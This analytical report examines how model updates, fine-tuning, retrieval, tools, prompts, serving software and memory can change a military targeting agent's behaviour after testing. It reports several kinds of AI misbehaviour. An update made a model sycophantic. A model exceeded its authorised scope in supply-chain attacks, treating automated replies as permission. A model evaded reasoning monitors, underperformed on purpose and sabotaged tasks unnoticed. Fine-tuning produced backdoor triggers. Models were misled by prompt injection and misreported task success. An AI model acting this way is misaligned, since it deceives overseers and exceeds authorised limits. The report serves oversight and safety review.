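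The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably favoured agreeable answers.

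Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of skills and behaviour, checks for dangerous uses, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and a trial with a small number of users. The test scores generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of that process. The company had to weigh the good results against a few testers' concerns, and it released the update.

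OpenAI monitored use over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the effect, and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It hadn't announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle.

Sycophancy in the targeting agent would be a serious fault, and the usual tests could easily miss it. Suppose an officer tells the agent he suspects that a warehouse holds missiles and asks it to check. A more agreeable model might give more weight to reports that support him. The site is inside the theatre and not on the no-strike list, so the gate passes the form, and the officer sees his own suspicion presented as a finding. Tests that use a set of sites without anyone's opinion of them would show no change in the model.

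The episode doesn't show how often vendors release faulty updates. OpenAI found and reversed this one within days, and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases. But its testers had far more access and experience than a military customer would, and they still missed a trait that ordinary users noticed almost at once.

### GPT-6 Astra against its predecessor

Different tests comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol point in opposite directions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Astra before its public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI counted how often a model carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others will install, on targets outside the scope of a security exercise. The exercise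 was entirely simulated, and the filters that normally block such activity were switched off. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, contrasts AISI's result with a more favorable figure from OpenAI's own tests.

| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
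| Cases in which the model went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Higher-severity misbehaviour flags in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks (OpenAI) | Baseline | About half as many |
| Ease of monitoring through the model's written reasoning (OpenAI) | Higher | Lower |

Taken alone, the first row is a reason to reject Astra and the second a reason to adopt it quickly. Both can be accurate because the tests put the models in different situations. AISI's setting was also severe, because it had removed a layer of protection that ordinary customers have. AISI warned that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation, but still considered it possible that Astra would attempt such an attack outside one.

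Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and the older GPT-5.5 never asked. A headquarters that relies on permission as a control, and tests only whether the agent asks first, would therefore record an improvement. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

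OpenAI reports that Astra has improved in ways a weapons reviewer would value. It is considerably better at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. For an agent that searches intelligence reports, some of them planted by an adversary, this could be the most important result in the comparison. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office settings. These are the vendor's own findings, though, and six days after release OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

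The loss in monitoring is easier to overlook. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI uses other software to scan this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra was better able than Sol to control what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But if the targeting agent's reviewers accepted a weak explanation of its choices because investigators could read its reasoning afterwards, the new version would undermine that part of their approval, even though it improved on other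 measures.

A new version does not always behave very differently from the last. In another set of AISI cybersecurity tests, described in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 used shortcuts or forbidden actions in 14.1 per cent of 475 runs, compared with 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 per cent for Sol. If the later models had about as many runs, chance could explain those differences.

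Vendors also stop some versions before release. Reuters's *OpenAI Shelves New AI Model after Internal Safety Tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also connects the decision to concern about unauthorised attacks. This counts in favour of OpenAI's own testing, which caught the kind of fault that AISI had measured in the previous model. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A customer moving from one public version to the next would skip the failed model and have no independent measure of how much its successor had changed.

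### Limits that relied on what the model couldn't do

A more capable version can also weaken safeguards outside the model. The gate in front of the targeting officer works only if the agent can't tamper with it or get around it. If security staff tested this with an older model, their evidence that the gate holds depends partly on that model's lack of skill.

Tests on AISI's simulated company network, Zero Energy, show how quickly such evidence can go out of date. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take control of the network's research section. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, although AISI had planted no route for an attacker to find. The typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

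The test was easier than attacking a defended military network. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no staff responded to the intrusion, an important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI had also told the models to break in, which nobody asks of the targeting agent, so the result doesn't suggest that the agent would attack its gate. But the rows of the approval that remain valid after a change of model need a further condition, that someone should repeat the gate's security tests when the new model is much better at breaking into networks.

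### Fine-tuning and its side effects

A force can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on selected examples and changes its weights. The headquarters might train the model on 2,000 past nomination forms that experienced officers had corrected, so that it writes forms in their style. Fine-tuning is cheap compared with building a model. It can change the model's behavior far beyond the subject of the examples, although people tend to describe it as an adjustment.

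*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gave the clearest demonstration that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answer contained an undisclosed security hole. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

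The researchers ran controls to find the cause. The effect didn't appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a security class. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered more than the code. In another variant, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, so tests without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

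In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI restored an affected model's normal behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

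The effect varies greatly in strength between models. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) repeated the insecure-code training on nine newer open models and found misaligned answers in only 0.68 per cent of cases, up from 0.07 per cent before the training. The rate was 0.96 per cent when the model had to answer in a structured data format and 0.42 per cent when it answered in ordinary prose. The targeting agent produces structured forms, so a headquarters that tested its tuned model only in conversation might underestimate how often it gives misaligned answers.

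All these experiments used deliberately bad training data, which a careful headquarters wouldn't choose. But Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that training on ordinary, benign datasets also weakened a model's refusal of harmful requests, though less than harmful data did. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20, was enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. Vendors have since changed their models and their checks on fine-tuning, so these figures may not apply to current models. This matters for military use because a force may want to remove some refusals on purpose, so that the model will discuss weapons and casualties, and nobody can assume that the training will remove only those.

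There is little public evidence on fine-tuning for military use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list two command systems that their developers have demonstrated, Scale AI's Defense Llama and the Chinese military's ChatBIT, but report no measurements of how fine-tuning changed either. They warn that developers who keep tuning a system for one setting may fit it too closely to the tests used there. For example, a system trained on many kinds of terrain and then repeatedly adjusted on trials in temperate Europe could get worse in the tropics, where nobody has tested it. The argument is plausible and consistent with what is generally known about machine learning, but they don't test it on a military system.

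For the targeting agent, the same thing could happen with the 2,000 corrected forms. If they all came from one theatre and mostly concerned air-defence sites, the tuned model might write better forms about those sites but become worse at recognising a clinic or a civilian convoy, which hardly appear in the examples. The headquarters would see the improvement immediately, because it works on air-defence sites every day.

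Vendor updates also add to the risks of fine-tuning, because the headquarters has to repeat its fine-tuning on the successor when the vendor retires the underlying model. The training file would be identical, with the same fingerprint, but it could affect the successor differently. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code had a strong effect on GPT-4o and almost none on the open models that Dickson tested. Evidence that the file was safe for the old model therefore doesn't show that it is safe for the new one.

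## Changes around an unchanged model: retrieval, tools, prompts and memory

Suppose the headquarters decides against fine-tuning and keeps the targeting agent on the vendor's 2 March release for a year. A program that compares the model's name with the record would find no change throughout. Meanwhile, staff may have connected new document feeds, a contractor may have updated the map tool, the vendor may have altered the software that runs the model, and the agent will have written many notes to itself. Any of these can change which targets the agent nominates.

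This happens because a model with fixed weights still computes its answer from its input, and the officer's request is a small part of that input. At every step, the control program assembles one long text from the request, the system instructions, the tool descriptions, passages from the latest search, the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's stored notes. The model processes all of it as a single sequence. If the request has 30 words and the whole text has 10,000, the request makes up 0.3 per cent of the input.

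### Retrieved documents

A typical search program cuts documents into passages, scores each passage by its similarity to the query, and copies only the highest-scoring few into the model's input. A new document can therefore change an answer by appearing in the results and by pushing another document out of them.

Suppose the targeting agent's search returns five passages. During testing, a query about one grid square returned four reports on a radar site and an old survey that mentioned a clinic next door. Two months later, a new feed has added three more reports on the radar, and all three score higher than the survey. The survey is still in the store, unchanged, but the model no longer reads it, so the form that reaches the officer does not mention the clinic. A rule that archives documents after a year could have the same effect.

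A new feed can also make an unchanged instruction ineffective. The agent's instructions require two independent reports before a nomination. If the new feed rewords a report from an existing feed, the agent may count the two versions as independent reports.

A model can take retrieved text as an instruction, because it receives instructions and information as words in the same sequence. An allied unit's patrol order might contain the line "treat all vehicles on this road as hostile". An officer would read this as a fact about what the ally told its own patrols. The model may do the same, or it may start treating the vehicles as hostile. Richard and colleagues point out that checks on the format, type or permitted range of incoming data don't catch this, because a harmful passage can be a well-formed report. An adversary can also plant such text on purpose. This is called prompt injection,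 and OpenAI tested Astra against it.

xAI's chatbot Grok 4 ran into a retrieval problem in July 2025. Willison (2025), who keeps a blog of links on AI, quotes the company's explanation. When users asked for the model's surname, it had none, so it searched the web and picked up a viral joke in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought, it searched for what xAI or the company's owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. xAI mitigated both problems by editing the prompts. The joke grew out of an incident earlier that month, so tests from before the incident could not have included it. xAI's explanation gives no figures, and the case illustrates how retrieval can go wrong without showing how often it does.

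Retrieval also makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose testers jam some of the sensor feeds to see how the targeting agent responds. The agent compensates by searching older documents, and its error rate rises. By Richard and colleagues' reasoning, the testers can't attribute the rise to the jamming alone, because the agent changed its own inputs in response. Its score also depends on which documents it found during the test.

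### Tool descriptions and tool results

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called a server provides the tools and publishes each one's name, plain-language description and accepted arguments. The control program copies this text into the model's input, and the model uses it to choose a tool, so whoever maintains a tool writes part of the agent's prompt.

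Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much the wording of a tool's description affects how often models use it. They gave models a question and two identical tools that could answer it, then edited only one tool's description. Adding one sentence in praise of the tool made GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model use it more than seven times as often as the other, and a combination of edits raised the ratio above eleven. Order also mattered. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool listed in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent.

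An accuracy test would have missed nearly all of this. GPT-4.1 got 81.0 per cent of the cases right with identical descriptions and 78.9 per cent with the flattering one. The targeting agent might likewise keep its score after a contractor connects a second, more confidently described map service, even though it no longer uses the map the reviewers examined. The ratios may not carry over, because Faghih and colleagues used single questions and models that are now old, and the effect of an edit varied by model.

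A new tool can lead an agent to stop asking a person a question it used to ask. *AT-AT* (2026), which describes software that rewrites an agent's tools after studying its past runs, gives an example from a telephone company test scenario. A customer with three lines wanted roaming switched on. Without a suitable lookup tool, the agent asked the customer which line was meant, queried two lines in turn and then made the change. With a new tool that finds a line from its phone number, the agent made the change immediately. Both runs earned full marks, so the scores did not reflect the missing question. The customer probably preferred not to be asked, but in a headquarters, answering such a question may be one of the points at which a person exercises control.

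The same tools can help one model and harm another. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave extra tools to agents that operate a computer through its screen, varying only the tools and the model. Success rose for a model that reasons at length before it acts and fell for one that doesn't. The non-reasoning model ignored the spreadsheet tools, called tools that didn't exist, and wrongly declared success in 33.0 per cent of 309 tasks, against 21.7 per cent for the reasoning model. A headquarters' test of a new tool with last year's model is therefore weak evidence of how the tool will work with this year's.

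A tool's output can matter as much as its description. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, examined the error messages of 150 widely used MCP servers. Many recommend steps meant for a human programmer, such as running a command in a terminal or opening a web page. When GitHub's server refused a request because it had received too many, its message advised only waiting, and agents recovered 6 per cent of the time. With a message that named the call to repeat, they recovered 88 per cent of the time. If a contractor rewords the error message of the no-strike lookup, the targeting agent might stop retrying a failed lookup and carry on without the result, and the gate would then have to catch the form.

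### Tools that change after approval

Users often approve a tool once, while its maintainers keep releasing new versions. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 releases of 39 tool servers and found 1,197 changes between releases in the inputs a tool accepted. Engineers would call 580 of these changes compatible, because every request that worked before still works, but 412 of the 580 also let the tool accept something new. In one case, a tool that runs commands on a computer gained an argument for choosing the command interpreter, so a restriction written for the old interpreter no longer determined what could run. For the targeting agent, the equivalent would be a new optional field in the sensor tool that lets the agent take a sensor away from another unit.

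Most of the 412 were probably minor. The researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an argument that controls what the tool acts on, where data goes or how something runs. A few servers accounted for most of those 76. The researchers chose official and popular servers rather than a random sample, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

Ameur and colleagues also looked at what eight software products do when an approved tool starts to accept more. None of the six whose behavior they could determine asked the user to approve the tool again. Visual Studio Code, a widely used programming editor, ties approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains in effect even if the tool changes under the same name.

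Over the 21 months of releases that the researchers sampled, asking about every change in a tool's definition would have produced 2,004 questions, 807 of them only about a new description or title. The researchers' own rule, which asks only when it can't rule out that the tool accepts something new, would have produced 645, and they worry that even this many would lead people to approve by habit. Their rule also ignores changes to descriptions, although Faghih and colleagues' results show that a description alone can redirect an agent.

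Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted changes across the whole public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertised, and 40.6 per cent had at least one change in which every identifier stayed the same. Rewritten descriptions account for much of the 40.6 per cent, and many of those edits may be trivial. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. The 40.6 per cent also includes 370 servers that had moved to a different internet host under the same name, and the protocol does not notify programs that already use them. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

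A military network would probably run vetted copies of its tools rather than follow a public registry. This would avoid the problem of moving hosts, but the contractor's own updates could still change the tools. The public registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions, so Kraishan's census could not cover changes in what the tools do.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) examines tool calls whose effects differ between versions of the same software. GitHub's server has a tool for creating code repositories, with an optional privacy setting. If an agent leaves the setting blank, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. Comparing the two versions' tool descriptions would reveal a difference, but the same check would miss a change in DBHub, a database tool. In read-only mode, an older release changed the database and a newer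 one refused the same request, although the relevant description was the same in both.

Suppose the no-strike lookup has an optional search radius that the agent always leaves blank. One release defaults to 500 metres and the next to 100. A hospital 300 metres from the proposed aim point then disappears from the results, even though the agent's request hasn't changed. The gate queries the same service, so it misses the hospital too unless its own request specifies a large enough radius. Specifying the value takes little effort and it works. When Kim and Kang explicitly requested a private repository, both releases created one.

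A tool can change while a call to it waits for a person's approval. Kim and Kang had GPT-5.6 Sol prepare a call to an invented tool, then updated the tool while the call was waiting for permission. In all 12 cases, the call went ahead with the new release's effect. Similarly, an officer who takes ten minutes to review a nomination form could approve it under one set of defaults, and the receiving system could then process it under another. The researchers propose binding each pending call to the release the model saw, and allowing a later release only if someone has checked that the particular call's effect stays within what the person approved. In a trial with six pending calls, this let through the three whose effects had stayed private and blocked the three whose effects had become public. Requiring the exact old release blocked all six, while approving the new release for every call let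 all six through.

### System instructions

The best-known failure from a changed instruction came in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic and other extremist remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it updated code upstream of the bot, which runs before the model answers. Wccftech reproduces xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that the faulty update was active for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone and context of the posts it read, including extremist ones.

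Only xAI could inspect its code, so this account rests on the company's word, and xAI had an interest in clearing its model. Musk had earlier described the bot as "too compliant to user prompts", which fits the account but doesn't confirm it. xAI's announced remedies of removing the old code, reorganising the system and publishing the new system prompt also fit. If the account is right, a check of the model's version on 8 July would have found nothing wrong.

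The incident also involved both the new instruction and the posts the model read. Extremist posts were on X before 7 July, and the instruction changed what the model did with them. A tester who tried the new instruction only on polite posts might have approved it.

Much smaller edits can do damage that is harder to detect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes several changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium to shorten users' waits, and on 7 April it reversed this after complaints. On 16 April it added an instruction limiting the length of the agent's messages, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. A broader set of tests then found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed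 the instruction on 20 April.

These changes didn't reach customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. The targeting agent would have been in that group because the headquarters runs its own control program and writes its own instructions. A force that buys a finished agent from a vendor wouldn't be in that group. The vendor can edit the agent's instructions, and the force's reviewers may never have read them.

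### Serving software

Direct access to a model does not protect against faults in the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. Separately, a misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't belong, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

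The remaining fault surfaced after a repair to an earlier one. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper error that sometimes returned completely wrong candidates for the next word. The company confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in other models. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. If the targeting agent had been running on an affected model, its record would still have shown the right model name and a temperature of 0.2.

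An agent that makes many requests is more exposed to such faults than a person who asks one question. If 0.8 per cent of requests are degraded independently and a nomination takes 40 requests, about 27 per cent of nominations contain at least one degraded step (1 − 0.992^40). Anthropic's routing faults were not independent, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Fewer nominations would then be affected, but each would contain many degraded steps. A degraded answer can also still be correct, so 27 per cent is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

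The faults also varied by supplier. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither service. For several weeks, a test of "Claude Sonnet 4" through one supplier would therefore have been a poor guide to its behaviour through another.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. A vendor would have at least as much trouble investigating complaints from a military headquarters whose prompts are secret. Anthropic announced on its public status page on 12 September that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). It published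 the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

### Memory

Memory is the only one of these channels that changes just because the agent is doing its job. Richard and colleagues' naval example, in which an agent keeps a task group's operational picture across watch rotations, shows how this can go wrong step by step. The agent draws on surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports, and decides for itself which to query based on where it judges the picture to have gaps.

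Suppose radar picks up a small vessel that isn't broadcasting its identity, and the agent notes that it is probably a militia boat. On the next watch, the agent looks for contacts without an identity, finds that this one already has one, and points the aircraft's camera elsewhere. The officer on the third watch sees a contact labeled a militia boat, which two earlier watches appear to have accepted. Nothing on the screen shows that the identity began as a guess from one radar track, or that the guess is why nobody looked again.

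Richard and colleagues argue that shared awareness improves here because every watch sees the same picture, but the officer becomes less able to judge it. They also cite tests in which agents' memories often failed to preserve causal information over long tasks. An agent might therefore remember the conclusion "militia boat" but not the reason for it.

These notes didn't exist during the pre-fielding tests, so the tests can't have covered them, and nothing prompts new tests unless someone declares a change. If the navy froze the memory at its tested state, each watch would inherit the ships' positions from the day of the test. Wiping the memory at every handover would be safer, but the relieving officer would start with no picture of the situation and the staff would have to rebuild it, which is the work the navy bought the agent to do. Freezing also makes less sense the better the agent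 is at its job, because a useful memory changes a lot after the tests.

A bug in Anthropic's Claude Code gives some idea of what happens when an agent loses memory. On 26 March 2026, the company shipped a change meant to clear the agent's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour's break, but the bug made it clear the reasoning at every later turn as well. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

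The link between memory and tools creates two further problems. Agents can store procedures as well as facts, and a stored procedure may remain in memory after the tools it was written for have changed. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,588 tasks, 397 of them set aside for testing, built around sets of tools that changed over six versions. Existing methods for learning procedures from experience helped at first, but the gains didn't reliably last as the tools changed. The best system completed only 42.3 per cent of tasks, though the size and poor documentation of the tool collection probably explain much of the low score. An agent can also end up with the wrong memory. In all three runs of one of Kim and Kang's tests, an agent reconnected to a different session and retrieved a task stored there, with an identical request and tool description.

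A headquarters could reduce the problem without freezing anything by storing observations with their source and time, keeping the agent's conclusions in a separate list, and letting each conclusion expire unless a new observation supports it. The third watch officer would then see "militia boat, inferred from one radar track, expired", and could send the aircraft to look. This would not restore the tested configuration, because the agent would still choose what to write down and which gaps to fill.

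### Who can change each channel, and who finds out

The table applies these findings to the targeting agent, on the assumption that the vendor's model name has stayed the same throughout.

| Channel | Who can change it | Whether anyone is notified | What a reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Owners of the feeds; staff who connect or archive sources; adversaries who plant reports | The store's log records additions, but nobody learns which passages dropped out of the results | A longer log and, if staff added a feed, a longer list of feeds |
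| Tool descriptions and accepted inputs | Whoever maintains the tool | Some software receives a notice of the change, but rarely asks for a new approval | A difference, if someone saved the old definitions and compares them |
| Tool behaviour behind the same description | Whoever maintains the tool | Only if the maintainer announces it | Nothing in the definition; possibly a different result from a repeated test call |
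| System instructions | Headquarters; also the vendor, if it supplies the finished agent | Headquarters, if it logs its own edits; for a vendor's edits, often after complaints | A new fingerprint on the headquarters' own file; nothing for instructions that the vendor holds |
| Serving software | Vendor, or the cloud company that hosts the model | Customers, possibly weeks later | The same model name and settings; perhaps stray characters or more failed steps |
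| Stored memory | The agent, in every session; anyone who can edit its notes | Nobody | The same software version and a larger file of notes |

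## Getting notice of vendor changes and control over their timing

If a vendor takes weeks to explain a fault in its serving software, officers will already have approved nominations that the faulty service helped write. Whether a headquarters can learn of a change in advance, or refuse it, depends mostly on where the model runs and what the contract requires of the vendor.

### Three places to run the model

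The targeting agent uses the vendor's hosted service, so the model runs in the vendor's data centres and the headquarters sends requests to it. A force can also use a government cloud, where a cloud company runs a copy of the model on systems reserved for official users. A third option is to hold the weights on its own network, which usually means choosing an open model because the makers of the strongest models rarely hand over their weights.

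| | Vendor's hosted service | Government cloud | Weights on the owner's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change | Whatever the vendor publishes or the contract requires | Owner approves each new model; the cloud company may still change its own software | Owner makes every change |
| Return to an old version | Until the vendor retires it | As long as the contract makes the cloud company keep a copy | As long as the owner keeps the files and the software that runs them |
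| Security fixes | Vendor applies them for all customers at once | Cloud company patches its software; a better model waits for approval | Owner has to find, test and install them |
| Vendor's access to the running model | Full | None, in the best-documented case | None |

The best-documented case is Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. The US Department of War has used it since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement. Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or to a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. It can't see the Department's prompts. A built-in monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new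 one, which the cloud provider and the Department test before anyone uses it in operations.

The same vendor's commercial model can behave differently. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A headquarters that tests on one service and fields on the other is therefore testing a different system from the one it will use.

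The software that serves the model can also change on a government cloud. The cloud company maintains it, so the owner needs notice of changes from that company as well as from the model's maker.

Keeping a model unchanged also has drawbacks. If OpenAI is right that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection much better than its predecessor, a headquarters that stays on the older model remains more vulnerable, and adversaries have more time to learn how to exploit that weakness. A force that hosts a model itself also has to patch the software around it, and each patch changes the reviewed configuration.

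### How long a pinned version lasts

Version pinning means keeping a system on one named vendor version until its owner decides to switch. On a hosted service, the vendor can end the pin by retiring that version. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish retirement dates, and four examples show how much the notice varies.

| Model | Vendor announced retirement | Vendor withdrew the model | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
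| GPT-4-32k (OpenAI) | 6 June 2024 | 6 June 2025 | 365 days |
| GPT-4.5 preview (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 91 days |
| Claude Opus 3 (Anthropic) | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 days |

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, which it had labelled a preview, less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic promised in its published policy to give at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a public model. These dates apply to the companies' own services, and cloud suppliers may set different ones. If the targeting agent had run on Claude Sonnet 3.5, its owner would have had 76 days to choose a successor, test it, and renew the finding that the agent can tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

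Anthropic also promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This would help an investigator reconstruct an old system if Anthropic agreed to run the model again, but it doesn't give customers the right to keep using the model.

### Can a vendor change a model that is already in use?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued this question in court. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the formal designations followed in March.

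Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page justification. He claimed that the company could disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could drift as Anthropic introduced new data. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. In later briefs, the Department's lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

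Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector stated that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic has no means to access it, alter it or shut it down. The Department did not contest this. The court, which ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims on 27 August, called the evidence undisputed. The account comes from Anthropic's own staff, but the Department was in a good position to contradict it, since Department staff test and approve each model.

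The court was less convincing on poisoned updates. It relied on the Department's testing of each new model and noted that the Department had offered no evidence that the tests would miss a planted weakness. But in the insecure-code experiments, researchers made a model that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular phrase, and it would have passed ordinary tests. So the Department's worry was technically reasonable, but it had little to do with Anthropic, because it applies equally to any vendor whose model the customer can't inspect, as the Department conceded.

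Anthropic lost its other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the judges also reasoned that training alone could constrain the Department's operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges pointed to Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency.

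The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. The California case depended on a statute about risks from an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers "any person". The dissenting judge in Washington would have required malicious intent under both.

Neither designation has reached a final outcome. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, and the California injunction blocks the other.

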